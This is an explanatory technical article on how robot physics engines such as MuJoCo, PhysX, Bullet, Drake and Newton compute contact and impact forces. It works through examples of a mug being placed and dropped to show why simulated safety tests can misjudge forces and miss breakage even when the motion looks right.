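# How faithfully robot physics simulators model contact, deformable objects and damage

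## What a safety test asks of a physics engine

A physics engine is a program that calculates how simulated objects move under gravity, motor forces and contact. Robot developers train and test their machines in such programs first, because real trials are slow and expensive and can injure people. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (Wong, Kang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the engine from the larger simulation platform that usually contains it. The platform adds the scene, the camera images, the robot models and the benchmark tasks. MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet are engines, while Isaac Sim and Habitat are platforms. If a robot arm bumps into a shelf, the engine computes what happens, and the platform supplies the robot's camera view.

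In a simulated test, a program called a policy controls the robot. The policy, now usually a trained neural network, chooses each action from sensor readings. One attempt at the task is an episode. When it ends, a scripted rule called a success checker labels it a success or a failure, and the success rate is the share of episodes labeled successes. MuJoCo's simulations are deterministic, according to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, so the same actions from the same start produce the same motion every time. Evaluators therefore vary the start. For example, Gymnasium, a collection of control benchmarks, adds random noise to the robot's initial state. The spread of outcomes then shows how well the policy performs from different starts under one set of simulated physics, but it isn't evidence that the physics is right.

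### A mug on a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a full mug of coffee from a table and put it on a shelf among other dishes. While the arm reaches, the engine has to predict the path of every link and whether any of them hits a glass. This is comparatively easy as long as the arm touches nothing, because its masses, lengths and motor characteristics determine how it moves.

Wong and colleagues define the handling of fragile objects by two limits on the contact load. The object slips below the lower limit and breaks above the upper one. If two flat fingers hold a mug from the sides, each must press with a force of at least N = mg/(2μ) to keep it from slipping. Here m is the mug's mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, the largest sideways force that the contact can bear divided by the force that presses the surfaces together. A full mug of 0.6 kg with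 μ = 0.5 needs about 6 newtons per finger, or about 12 if the ceramic is wet and μ drops to 0.25. The upper limit has no simple formula because it depends on the thickness of the wall, the shape of the fingertips and any hairline crack that the mug already has.

The arm can carry the mug along exactly the right path and still spill the coffee, because spilling depends on how the liquid sloshes. If the simulated scene contains a rigid mug and no liquid, the arm can swing violently without spilling anything.

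The last moment is the placement. If the fingers open too early and the mug falls 5 cm, it reaches the shelf at about 1 metre per second, with a momentum of about 0.6 newton-seconds (treating mug and coffee as one solid lump). If the shelf stops it in 5 milliseconds, the average force is 120 newtons. If the stop takes half a millisecond, as it might for hard ceramic on a hard shelf, it is 1,200 newtons. In both cases the mug may come to rest upright in the same place.

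### Motion, force and event

The example calls for three kinds of prediction. Motion predictions cover where things go, such as the arm's path and where the mug comes to rest. Force predictions cover how hard things press on one another. Event predictions cover whether something has happened that changes the situation, such as the mug slipping, the coffee spilling, a cloth tearing or the ceramic breaking.

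A simulator can get one of these right and still get the others wrong. The two falls above have the same motion except for a few milliseconds, but their forces differ tenfold. A force error is also harder to notice than a mug floating above the shelf, because a mug that lands with a tenth of the true force looks normal on video.

Slips, spills and breakage require different things of a simulation. An engine simulates slipping, accurately or not, through its ordinary calculation of friction and motion. A spill can occur only if the simulation contains a liquid. Breakage usually needs a separate damage model, a rule that converts simulated force or a similar quantity into damage. In MuJoCo, for example, the physics state (the quantities the engine carries forward in time) consists of positions, velocities, the internal states of actuators and a buffer of past control and sensor values. It does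 not include cracks, so a user who wants a mug that can break has to add a damage model.

A test of task success may need the simulator to get only the motion right. For the mug task, a reasonable checker would test whether the mug ends up upright, at rest and within a few centimetres of its target. Forces matter to this test only if they change the mug's final state. If the simulated friction is too high, for instance, the mug stays in a grip that a real mug would slip out of, and the success rate comes out too high. But if the simulated fingers press twice as hard as real ones and the mug still ends up where it should, the test result is correct.

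A safety test checks different things: whether any finger pressed harder than the mug can bear, whether the arm hit something or someone on the way and how hard, and whether anything spilled or cracked. The result can depend on the worst millisecond of the episode, and the final position may not matter.

Omitting an event from a simulator also biases the results in only one direction, toward undercounting that event. If 90 of 100 real attempts leave the mug on the shelf and 15 crack a mug, a simulator with perfect motion but no model of breakage would correctly report 90 successes but miss all 15 cracks. Running another 10,000 episodes would not help, since none of them could contain a crack.

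### The reality gap, and two ways to narrow it

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and what happens on the real robot under matched conditions. Wong and colleagues put a number on it. For a policy π and a score ψ on which higher is better, the gap is

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

the score in simulation minus the score in reality. On this definition the gap belongs to a policy and a score, and a simulator has no single gap of its own. In the imaginary test with the mugs, the gap is zero if ψ is the success rate. If ψ is the share of episodes without breakage, the gap is 15 percentage points, for the same simulator and the same policy.

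Developers have two standard remedies, system identification and domain randomization. System identification means fitting the simulator's masses, friction, damping and controller gains to recordings of the real system. MuJoCo has included a toolbox for this since version 3.5.0 of February 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Domain randomization means training or testing the policy over many values of the parameters that remain uncertain, so that it does not come to depend on one value. Developers commonly vary friction, payload and the delay between command and movement.

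Both remedies adjust only the parameters that the simulator already has. If the recordings contain only positions, a fit can reproduce the motion but get the contact forces badly wrong, because many different contact settings bring a mug to rest in the same spot. Randomization can't vary a mug's breaking strength if the simulator doesn't model breakage. So a developer can apply both remedies carefully, see success rates in simulation and reality converge, and still know little about forces or damage.

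### One physics step

An engine cuts time into short intervals called physics steps, or timesteps, usually 1 to 4 milliseconds long, and repeats the same calculation for each. A ten-second episode at 2 milliseconds takes 5,000 of them. The calculation has four stages:

1. Collision detection. From the current positions the engine works out which pairs of shapes touch or overlap, where, and how deeply.
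2. Contact forces. The engine computes the forces that push the touching objects apart and resist sliding between them. Together with gravity and the motors, these forces determine every object's acceleration. Engines differ most at this stage, because each rests on its own simplified law of contact.
3. Velocity update. In the simplest scheme, the new velocity is the old one plus the acceleration times the length of the step.
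4. Position update. The new position is the old one plus the new velocity times the length of the step.

In MuJoCo, a single function, mj_step, does all of this. It computes the current acceleration, detecting collisions early in that calculation and computing contact forces near the end. A numerical integrator then advances the state by one timestep. Newton, a newer engine, follows the same order but uses two calls, one for collision detection and one for the rest.

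Stage 2 is hard because contacts affect one another. If one finger presses harder on the mug, the force at the other finger changes, and the force at the shelf may change too. Engines commonly approximate all the contact forces together through repeated passes, called solver iterations, and stop after a set number or when the forces have nearly stopped changing. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* gives sample settings for a Franka arm (a common research robot) picking up a cube, with steps of 1/120 of a second, two substeps per step, and 20 solver iterations.

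One substep then lasts about 4.2 milliseconds, roughly eight times as long as the mug's half-millisecond hard landing. If an engine with these settings stops the mug within a single substep, it spreads the same 0.6 newton-seconds over the whole substep. The mug still stops where it should, but the calculated force is about 144 newtons, while the real average was 1,200.

### The engines in use in late 2026

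Five engine families account for most of the work that bears on robot safety tests. The benchmarks in the table are examples.

| Engine | Who develops it | Platforms and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp | Google DeepMind; for MuJoCo Warp, jointly with NVIDIA | Gymnasium's Humanoid and related control tasks |
| PhysX | NVIDIA | Isaac Sim, with VLN-CE-Isaac (route-following for legged robots); SAPIEN, with ManiSkill (object handling); AI2-THOR, with ALFRED (household chores) |
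| Bullet | Open-source project begun by Erwin Coumans | PyBullet; Habitat, with VLN-CE (route-following); iGibson (moving through cluttered rooms) |
| Drake | Toyota Research Institute | None among the platforms that Wong and colleagues compare |
| Newton | Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, under the Linux Foundation | Isaac Lab; Isaac Sim 6.0, experimentally |

MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", began at Roboti. Google DeepMind bought it in October 2021 and published the source code in May 2022, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*. MuJoCo Warp is a rewrite for NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of simulated scenes in parallel. It came out of beta with MuJoCo 3.5.0.

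Newton is a recent physics engine that combines several solvers. Its three founders transferred the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host for open-source software, in September 2025, while it was still in beta (Linux Foundation, 2025). Çelebi (2026) reported the release of version 1.0 on 17 March 2026. MuJoCo Warp is its main solver for rigid bodies. Kamino, from Disney Research, handles mechanisms whose links form closed loops, and other solvers cover cables, cloth, rubber parts and loose ground such as gravel. NVIDIA's Isaac Sim still runs on PhysX but also offers Newton, with support that NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 6.0 describe as experimental. Newton is also the name of an older, unrelated engine that comes with the platform CoppeliaSim, and of MuJoCo's default solver, which is a numerical method.

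Because of this modular design, naming the engine doesn't adequately describe a test. Newton's MuJoCo solver uses MuJoCo's own collision detection by default, but Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* documents an option to switch it off and use contacts from Newton's separate collision code. The robotics company Skild AI does this when it simulates the assembly of computer racks, and it also uses a contact model inspired by Drake, in which pressure spreads over a patch of surface instead of acting at a few points. Two teams can therefore both truthfully report that they tested in Newton with MuJoCo Warp, even if they computed contacts by different methods.

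Vendors advertise these engines mainly by speed. NVIDIA puts MuJoCo Warp at 252 times the speed of MJX, an earlier GPU version of MuJoCo, on locomotion tasks and at 475 times on manipulation, both on the same model of NVIDIA graphics card. These are the vendor's own figures for running time, and they don't show whether a simulated mug lands with the right force. A user could use the extra speed to run shorter physics steps, which may improve accuracy, or to run more episodes with the same errors in each. In the same announcement, NVIDIA credits the pressure-patch model with higher fidelity and better transfer to real robots, but supports this with demonstrations and customer projects, not measured forces. Wong and colleagues warn that a simulator's support for cloth or soft bodies does not mean that anyone has validated it for folding real cloth.

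An engine's results can also change from one version to the next. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.7.0, released in April 2026, introduced a new method of integrating the rotation of free bodies (objects attached to nothing) for two of the engine's integrators. Version 3.8.1 restricted the method in May because it let bodies in contact gain energy, and version 3.11.0 replaced it in July. Another April release made pairs of convex shapes produce several contact points by default. A mug on a shelf is a free body in contact, so with those integrators the same scene file could have produced three somewhat different landings between spring and late summer. A result from such a test is hard to interpret or repeat without the version number and solver settings.

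## How engines compute contact between rigid bodies

A mug standing on a shelf touches it at several points around its base. In every physics step, the engine must calculate how hard the shelf pushes at each point and how strongly friction resists sliding there. Real ceramic and wood deform slightly where they touch, and this deformation determines the forces. Simulating it in full would take a great deal of computing time, so engines treat most objects as rigid. Because a rigid body has no deformation from which to calculate a force, engines need rules about which forces and motions can occur together.

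### Three laws of ideal contact

The Signorini condition covers pushing. If φ is the gap between two surfaces at a contact point and f_N is the force that pushes them apart, then

φ ≥ 0, f_N ≥ 0 and φ·f_N = 0.

The gap between two rigid bodies and the normal contact force between them must each be zero or positive, and their product must be zero. The bodies therefore never overlap, never pull on each other, and push only when they touch. Robotics engines usually apply this condition to velocities. Where two surfaces already touch, either they separate and the force is zero, or they stay together and may push on each other.

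Coulomb's law limits friction. The sideways force f_T can't exceed the pushing force times the friction coefficient:

|f_T| ≤ μ·f_N.

All the forces that satisfy this condition, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone called the friction cone. A higher μ makes the cone wider.

The maximum dissipation principle says which of these forces acts when a body slides: the one that takes the most energy out of the motion. It points straight against the sliding velocity v_T and has the full strength that Coulomb's law permits:

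f_T = −μ·f_N·v_T/|v_T|.

A 0.6 kg mug presses on the shelf with about 6 newtons. With μ = 0.5, friction can reach about 3 newtons. If someone pushes the mug sideways with 2 newtons, friction also rises to 2 newtons and the mug stays put. If the push is 4 newtons, the mug slides and friction opposes it with about 3 newtons.

Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Contact Models in Robotics* that these laws are still hypotheses, but judge them better than the simplified versions that engines use instead.

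### Why the combined problem is hard

The laws allow three cases at each contact. The surfaces separate and the force is zero, they stick and the force lies anywhere in the friction cone, or they slide and the force lies on the edge of the cone, with friction opposing the motion. The engine can't determine in advance which case applies, because that depends on the velocity after the step, which depends on the force the engine is calculating. When a gripper sets a mug on a shelf, the mug may have four contacts with the shelf and two with the fingers, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations of cases. The engine also can't solve the contacts one at a time, because a force at any of them changes the velocities at the others.

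A single statement can cover all three cases. Let f be the whole force at a contact, v the velocity there, K the friction cone and n the direction straight out of the surface. Then f must lie in K, and the vector

u = v + μ·|v_T|·n

must lie in the dual cone K*, which contains every vector at no more than a right angle to all the forces in K. Finally, f and u must be perpendicular. This is a nonlinear complementarity problem, or NCP. The term μ·|v_T|·n, called the De Saxcé correction, makes the statement come out right for sliding. When a body slides without lifting off, friction contributes −μ·f_N·|v_T| to the product of f and u, and the correction adds the same amount back, so the product is zero.

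An NCP is not convex, so a solver that always moves toward a better answer can get stuck before reaching the best one, and there may be several correct answers or infinitely many. The laws also don't make force a function of position, because the Signorini condition permits any pushing force at zero gap. A graph of force against gap is therefore vertical there, and a tiny numerical error in the gap can't be used to work out the force.

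Engines avoid these difficulties by giving up part of the contact laws, and Le Lidec and colleagues classify the engines by which part they give up. A linear complementarity problem (LCP) replaces the round friction cone with a flat-sided pyramid. This keeps the Signorini condition but makes friction depend on the direction of sliding. A cone complementarity problem (CCP) omits the De Saxcé correction, which makes the problem convex but breaks the Signorini condition during sliding. RaiSim, an engine that researchers have used to train four-legged robots, restores the Signorini condition, but its friction no longer points exactly against the motion.

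### MuJoCo: convex and soft

MuJoCo solves a version of the CCP. Without the correction, the perpendicularity condition for a sliding contact becomes f_N·v_N = μ·f_N·|v_T|, where v_N is the speed at which the surfaces separate. If the contact force isn't zero, v_N must equal μ·|v_T|, so the sliding body moves away from the surface while the surface is still pushing it, and ends up gliding slightly above it. In the basic CCP, the gap is the step length times μ times the sliding speed. For a mug with μ = 0.5 sliding at 0.2 metres per second, with 2-millisecond steps, the gap is 0.2 mm.

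Shorter steps reduce the distance, but an early version of *A Theory of Irrotational Contact Fields* (2023), a paper from the Toyota Research Institute, reports that gliding persists in MuJoCo's model and in SAP, a solver used in Drake, no matter how short the step is. Both models include damping, and users need enough of it for their application but not so much that objects visibly glide.

MuJoCo also softens contact on purpose. According to MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, the engine gives each contact a desired acceleration, which works like a spring and a damper:

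a_ref = k·δ − b·v_N.

Here δ is the depth of overlap, k the stiffness and b the damping. In the simplest case, the actual acceleration is a mixture of this one and the acceleration a_free that the body would have without the contact:

a = d·a_ref + (1 − d)·a_free.

The weight d, called impedance, lies strictly between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 would mean perfectly hard contact, so MuJoCo can only approximate it closely.

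This determines how far an object sinks into a shelf. At rest, a and v_N are zero and a_free is −g, so for a single contact the overlap is δ = (1 − d)·g/(d·k). With d = 0.9 and k = 3,000 per second squared, that is about 0.36 mm. The formula doesn't include mass, so an empty mug and a full one sink equally far, whereas on a real elastic surface the full one would sink farther. Here k is an acceleration per metre of overlap, not a material's stiffness in newtons per metre.

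Because its contacts are soft, MuJoCo's contact problem has exactly one solution, which the engine can find quickly, by default with Newton's method. The softness also allows the engine to run the calculation backwards and infer contact forces from a recorded motion. This is impossible with perfectly hard contact, because pushing on a wall that doesn't move produces the same motion with 10 newtons as with 100.

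Researchers disagree about whether the softness makes the simulation better or worse. MuJoCo's developers regard hard contact and soft convex contact as two approximations of reality. They argue that every real material gives a little, and that an object that has sunk into a soft surface does rise as it starts to slide. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo derives the amount of softness from the masses in the scene to make the calculation easier, without physical justification. They also point out that it softens friction, so an object that should stick can creep. The developers' argument is reasonable for a rubber fingertip with parameters fitted to it. It is much weaker for a ceramic mug on a hard shelf, where the real deformation is tiny and the height at which the simulated mug glides depends on friction, speed and numerical settings.

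MuJoCo also doesn't store how a surface deformed in earlier contacts, so each new contact starts as if the surface had regained its shape. If a finger presses into real foam, pulls back faster than the foam recovers and presses again, the second push should meet less resistance at first.

### PhysX: hard contact and a speed limit

PhysX normally treats contact as hard. It calculates an impulse (force multiplied by time) that stops two bodies from approaching each other. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How are penetration forces calculated in PhysX 4 and 5* explains that the impulse depends on the approach speed, the restitution and the effective mass, which is the bodies' inertia at the contact point. The formula doesn't include how long the contact lasts, so the force calculated for the falling mug's landing depends on the length of the time step.

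Because time advances in steps, a moving body can overlap another before the engine detects the contact. PhysX then adds a Baumgarte correction, an extra separation speed proportional to the overlap:

extra speed = β × overlap / step length.

The factor β, the fraction of the overlap to be removed in one step, is 0.8 in PhysX 4 and adaptive in PhysX 5. With a β of 0.8 and a step of 4 milliseconds, an overlap of 1 mm gives a separation speed of 0.2 metres per second, and an overlap of 2 cm gives 4 metres per second.

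A limit on the separation speed prevents such jumps. A PhysX source file included in the game engine Flax lists a maximum de-penetration velocity for each body and a maximum contact impulse. With a speed limit of 1 metre per second, for example, the engine can remove at most 4 mm of overlap in a 4-millisecond step, and the bodies stay visibly merged for several steps. According to the documentation for Unity, a game engine with the same setting, very high values can cause instability and very low ones may fail to separate the objects.

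PhysX is designed to keep the correction out of the bodies' later motion. It first runs passes called position iterations, which include the extra speed, and moves the bodies accordingly. It then runs velocity iterations without the extra speed and carries the resulting velocity into the next step. The engine reports contact forces after both, so the artificial push should not affect them. With too few passes, however, some of the push remains in the reported forces, according to the same reply, and PhysX's simulated force sensors give the same values. A test that compares these readings with a force limit could therefore fail a robot because of a push that only corrected a numerical error.

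NVIDIA's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that PhysX creates contact points once two shapes come closer than the sum of their contact offsets, which may be before they touch. A smaller distance, the rest offset, determines where the shapes settle. In the forum thread *Physx rigid body dynamics resting contact*, a user found that objects overlapped with a rest offset of zero, and solved the problem by adjusting the offset.

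PhysX calculates friction at up to two anchor points per contact patch. Its projected Gauss-Seidel solver treats friction in the two sideways directions separately, while the newer TGS solver combines them, according to NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics*. Since version 5.1, users can replace hard contact with a spring and damper by setting a negative restitution. NVIDIA says this works best when the contact points stay roughly the same from step to step, which may not happen with complex meshes.

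### Bullet: one contact at a time

Bullet is also designed to model hard contact. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, describe its method as a mixed LCP solved by projected Gauss-Seidel, which PhysX also offers. Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut (2024), in *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation*, class recent versions of Bullet as solving the NCP because they use the round friction cone instead of a pyramid.

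A Gauss-Seidel pass goes through the contacts in order. At each one, the solver holds all the other forces fixed and calculates the pushing force that would stop the surfaces from approaching. If the result is negative, it sets the force to zero, because contacts can't pull. It then calculates the friction force that would stop the sliding, and shortens it if it lies outside the friction cone. Changing the forces at one contact disturbs the contacts already solved, so the solver repeats the pass.

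A solver that stops early can underestimate contact forces. Suppose a 10 kg box rests on a 1 kg crate, and the solver starts from zero forces and always handles the floor contact first. In the first pass, the floor supports only the crate, because the computed force between box and crate is still zero. The solver then computes part of that force, which the floor supports in the second pass, and so on. Each pass removes one eleventh of the remaining error, so after 10 passes the floor carries about 61% of the total weight. If both objects weigh the same, each pass halves the error, and the floor carries 99.9% after 10 passes. Starting from the previous step's forces can reduce the number of passes needed, as long as the contacts stay the same.

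Bullet stops after a fixed maximum number of passes, even if the forces haven't settled. When they haven't, a crate resting on the floor sinks into it, and a Baumgarte correction pushes it back out over the following steps. Bullet's equations therefore come close to the ideal laws, but its solutions may still violate them. Each pass takes little computation, and the fixed maximum puts a predictable upper limit on computing time. The drawback is that objects visibly overlap, especially where something heavy rests on something light.

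### Drake: compliant contact and pressure fields

Drake starts from a law for the force itself. In the form that Acosta and colleagues give, the pushing force is

f_N = k·δ·(1 + b·δ̇),

where δ is the depth of overlap, δ̇ the speed at which it grows, k the stiffness in newtons per metre and b the dissipation. If δ or the bracket is negative, the force is zero, so the contact never pulls. This is the Hunt-Crossley model. Its damping grows with the overlap, and the force therefore starts from zero at first touch. An ordinary spring and damper would produce a sudden jump in force at that moment, and could pull on the bodies as they separate.

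The law relaxes the Signorini condition's ban on overlap, but the overlap now represents real deformation. With k = 10,000 newtons per metre, the 0.6 kg mug sinks about 0.6 mm into the shelf, and a mug of twice the weight sinks twice as far. Drake combines the stiffnesses k₁ and k₂ of two bodies as k₁·k₂/(k₁ + k₂), so the combined stiffness depends mostly on the softer body.

Stiffness also determines how long an impact lasts. Without damping or gravity, a spring of stiffness k stops a mass m in (π/2)·√(m/k). For the falling mug and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, this is about 12 milliseconds, with an average force of about 50 newtons. A hard shelf might stop the mug in half a millisecond, which would require a stiffness of about 6 million newtons per metre.

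Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation* describes two solvers that solve different equations, and a setting selects between them. TAMSI solves the nonlinear equations of compliant contact with a smoothed version of Coulomb friction. Acosta and colleagues note that, unlike Bullet, it must reach an accurate solution in each step. SAP, which Drake's developers now prefer, makes the problem convex. It relaxes the Signorini condition much as MuJoCo does and produces the same gliding, but Drake derives the softness from physical parameters instead of choosing it for numerical convenience. The original SAP had its own compliance law and couldn't use Hunt-Crossley. In *Irrotational Contact Fields*, Castro, Han and Masterjohn (2023) removed that restriction with convex approximations of more complex contact laws, including Hunt-Crossley with Coulomb friction.

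Drake can also replace contact points with patches, using a method called pressure-field contact. Each soft body has a fixed pressure field inside it, zero at the surface and rising inward. When two such bodies overlap, the engine finds the surface where their pressures are equal and adds up the pressure over it to get the contact force. Drake calls this method hydroelastic contact for historical reasons, according to *Pressure Field Contact*, a page by the model's developer.

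Patches reproduce effects that depend on the area of contact. If two fingers hold a mug at one point each, simple point friction lets the mug rotate freely about the line between those points, while a patch resists the rotation. The force also changes more smoothly, because a patch grows or shrinks gradually, whereas contact points appear and disappear abruptly. *Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches* (2021) introduced a version for Drake that computes these patches in real time.

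The pressures are still a simplification because they depend only on depth. Pressing on one spot of real rubber also makes the surface around it sink, which this leaves out. Drake's *Estimation of Hydroelastic Parameters* gives formulas for choosing the pressure from a body's shape and elasticity. These formulas assume small deformations, as in Hertz's theory of elastic contact.

### Newton: a choice of solvers

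In Newton, the contact law depends on the chosen solver. MuJoCo Warp uses MuJoCo's convex, softened contact, so bodies can still glide and overlap slightly. NVIDIA's announcement does not specify the contact law for Kamino, the solver for mechanisms with closed loops.

Replacing MuJoCo Warp's contact points with Newton's pressure patches doesn't change the solver, so the patches better describe where and over what area the bodies touch but don't restore the Signorini condition. Newton uses patches only if both shapes have hydroelastic contact enabled. Otherwise it uses contact points.

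NVIDIA's sample code sets the pressure to rise by 10¹¹ pascals per metre of depth. Against a rigid surface, a patch of one square centimetre would have a stiffness of 10 million newtons per metre, enough in principle to stop the mug in under half a millisecond. The engine would need time steps much shorter than that to reproduce the stop.

| Engine | Contact law | Solver | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
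| MuJoCo | Convex contact with added softness | Newton's method by default | Slight overlap at rest; sliding objects glide above the surface |
| PhysX | Hard contact; spring and damper as an option | Gauss-Seidel passes (PGS or TGS) | Leftover overlap; correction forces in reported forces |
| Bullet | Hard contact with Coulomb friction | Projected Gauss-Seidel with a maximum number of passes | Leftover overlap, especially with heavy objects on light ones |
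| Drake | Compliant contact at points or over pressure patches | TAMSI or SAP | Overlap that grows with load; gliding with SAP |
| Newton with MuJoCo Warp | MuJoCo's law, with pressure patches as an option | Newton's method in NVIDIA's examples | As in MuJoCo |

### Why a table's leg forces are not unique

Even an exact solution of the three laws may not determine the forces uniquely. Suppose a rigid table that weighs 200 newtons stands on a rigid floor, with its centre of mass in the middle. The forces on its four legs must add up to 200 newtons and must not tip the table forward or sideways, which gives three equations for four unknown forces. Each leg may carry 50 newtons, or two diagonally opposite legs may carry 100 each and the other two nothing. Any weighted average of these two solutions is also correct, and the table stands still in all of them.

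On a real floor, small deformations determine how the table's weight is divided among its legs. If one leg is 0.1 mm too short and each foot presses on the floor like a spring with a stiffness of 1 million newtons per metre, the short leg and the one diagonally opposite carry 25 newtons each, and the other two carry 75 each. If the springs are a hundred times softer, all four forces are within about 0.3 newtons of 50. A simulation with softened contacts could therefore show the table in the right place but with its weight spread evenly, unlike the real table's.

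The same thing happens with friction. The floor can push two of the table's feet toward each other with equal force, and the table won't move as long as both forces stay inside their friction cones. Le Lidec and colleagues call such forces internal and found that Gauss-Seidel solvers tend to add them in amounts the solver doesn't control. They prefer the solution with the smallest total force, because internal forces may not match what a force sensor measures. MuJoCo always gives a unique answer, since its added softness makes one distribution of forces the best, but that answer doesn't take into account which leg is short.

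When more contacts hold an object than are necessary, the object's motion alone doesn't determine the force at each contact. If a robot hand holds a mug with four fingers, for example, a simulator could reproduce the mug's motion perfectly and still put twice the correct load on the thinnest part of the ceramic.

### Solvers for both soft and hard contact

In 2024, Carpentier and colleagues proposed a solver that can handle contacts of any softness, including none, so users can choose the softness to suit the material. It keeps the NCP and adds a compliance R, the amount by which a contact gives for each unit of force. R is positive for rubber and zero for ideally rigid contact, in which case the three laws apply unchanged.

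A problem with R = 0 can have many solutions, as the table does, and is then hard to solve numerically. Carpentier and colleagues therefore add temporary softness in each pass, centred on the forces from the previous pass. Its effect disappears as the forces stop changing, whereas the softness in MuJoCo remains in the final answer. Their algorithm, ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), also handles all contacts together, which helps when a heavy object rests on a light one. They demonstrate it on a stack of 15 cubes with more than 60 contact points and masses increasing from 1 kg at the bottom to 10,000 kg at the top.

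They report that the solver is competitive with older methods on simple problems and outperforms them on scenes with dozens of contacts and very unequal masses. Castro and colleagues also handle surfaces from soft to nearly rigid, but they do so by approximating the contact law with a convex problem. With either method, the user still has to measure or estimate the compliance of each contact, such as a ceramic mug on a wooden shelf.

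## Accuracy of simulated impacts and impact forces

During an impact, the contact force rises from zero to a peak and falls back to zero, often within a few milliseconds. Researchers who check physics engines against real impacts usually film the moving object and compare its path with the simulated one. Few measure the force, and the simulated force can be far off even when the path is right, as a calculation with a falling mug shows.

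### The peak force on a falling mug

Suppose an empty mug of 0.3 kg falls 0.5 m onto a table. It lands at v = √(2gh) = 3.13 metres per second. Treat the contact as an undamped spring of stiffness k, and ignore the mug's weight, which is small next to the impact force. The mug stops when the spring has taken up all its kinetic energy, so ½·m·v² = ½·k·δ², where δ is the greatest compression. This gives δ = v·√(m/k), and the peak force is

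F_max = k·δ = v·√(k·m).

The rebound takes as long as the stop, so the whole contact lasts π·√(m/k).

| Contact stiffness | Peak force | Contact time | Greatest compression | Rebound speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 N/m | 170 N | 17 ms | 17 mm | 3.13 m/s |
| 1,000,000 N/m | 1,700 N | 1.7 ms | 1.7 mm | 3.13 m/s |
| 10,000,000 N/m | 5,400 N | 0.5 ms | 0.5 mm | 3.13 m/s |

In all three rows, the tabletop reverses the mug's momentum with the same impulse, about 1.9 newton-seconds. A mug that breaks at 1,000 newtons would survive the softest landing and break in the other two.

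A real mug loses energy and rebounds more slowly, but its rebound speed still doesn't determine the impact force. For a linear spring with damping b, the restitution (the separation speed divided by the approach speed) depends only on the damping ratio b/(2·√(k·m)). If a contact is a hundred times stiffer and has ten times the damping, the mug bounces just as high but the force is ten times as great. MuJoCo has separate settings for the damping ratio and a time constant. Halving the time constant at the same damping ratio makes the contact last about half as long and roughly doubles the force, with much the same bounce.

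A precise recording of the motion does contain some information about stiffness. The mug leaves the softest contact in the table about 15 milliseconds later than the middle one, so at the same moment just after the bounce it is about 5 cm lower. Between the two stiffer contacts, the difference is only 1.2 milliseconds, or about 4 mm in height, although the force triples. Motion data can therefore rule out a contact that is much too soft, but they are little help in estimating the force once the contact is fairly stiff.

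### Cube tosses and a jumping robot

In 2021, Acosta and colleagues compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with real impacts, using 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a table and 22 jump landings by Cassie, a two-legged robot. For each toss, they started the simulated cube in the same state as the real one and compared its position and rotation with the recording. They also fitted each engine's contact parameters to the data, so an engine with default settings could do worse than their results suggest.

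All three engines reproduced inelastic impacts, in which the cube hardly rebounded, well but failed to capture elastic ones. In a safety test, a simulator may therefore get a dropped object's first landing roughly right but put the next one, perhaps off the edge of the table, in the wrong place.

The fitted friction coefficients were 0.10, 0.22 and 0.36, depending on the engine, whereas a direct measurement gave 0.18. The cube and the table were the same in all cases, so the differences come from the engines and the fitting. A fitted coefficient can compensate for errors elsewhere in the contact model, and it may then be wrong for any other task. For example, the force each of two fingers needs to hold a 0.3 kg object of the same material is about 8 newtons using the measured coefficient, but ranges from about 4 to 15 newtons using the fitted ones.

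The engines also produced different forces. In MuJoCo, impacts lasted longer and had lower peak forces, as expected from its softened contacts. Acosta and colleagues compared only the simulated motion with the real recordings, so their study doesn't show which engine's forces were more accurate.

They then varied the contact parameters to see how much the fit depended on them. For the cube, the error hardly changed as long as the contacts were stiff enough. Predicting where the cube ends up therefore doesn't require an exact stiffness, but predicting the peak force reliably does, and even 550 tosses aren't enough to determine it.

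For Cassie, however, the engines reproduced landings accurately only with the correct stiffness and damping, probably because the robot stays on the ground after it lands. Its weight keeps pressing on its feet while its legs bend, so the stiffness and damping of the contact affect the motion of the whole body. The engines captured most of this motion, but part of the remaining error came from differences between the real Cassie and its simulated model, not from contact.

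These results describe the engines of 2021, before Newton existed. Drake's developers have since come to prefer a different solver, and MuJoCo has changed many times. The study also didn't include PhysX, so it offers no direct evidence about Isaac Sim.

### Later tests with real cubes

Since then, researchers have used recorded cube tosses mainly to test new simulation methods, and less often to compare engines again. In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network with no built-in contact rules. After training on 8 to 16 real trajectories, it predicted the cube's motion more accurately than established robotics simulators. Random variation between tosses therefore cannot explain all of the simulators' error.

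*Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar test with 570 recorded tosses. The researchers first adjusted the contact and inertia parameters of NVIDIA's Warp simulator by hand until its tosses resembled the recorded ones. They then generated 10,000 simulated tosses to train a neural network, refined it on 400 real tosses and tested it on 85 others. They scored only the position of the cube's centre and its orientation, so this test did not check the impact forces either.

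In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) also used the cube tosses, with a version of MuJoCo that shortens its time steps during contact. They argue that MuJoCo needs stiff settings to simulate hard contact realistically and that softer ones strongly increase the reality gap. This agrees with the threshold Acosta and colleagues found for the cube. Some developers soften contacts anyway because it makes the simulation easier to use for automatic optimization.

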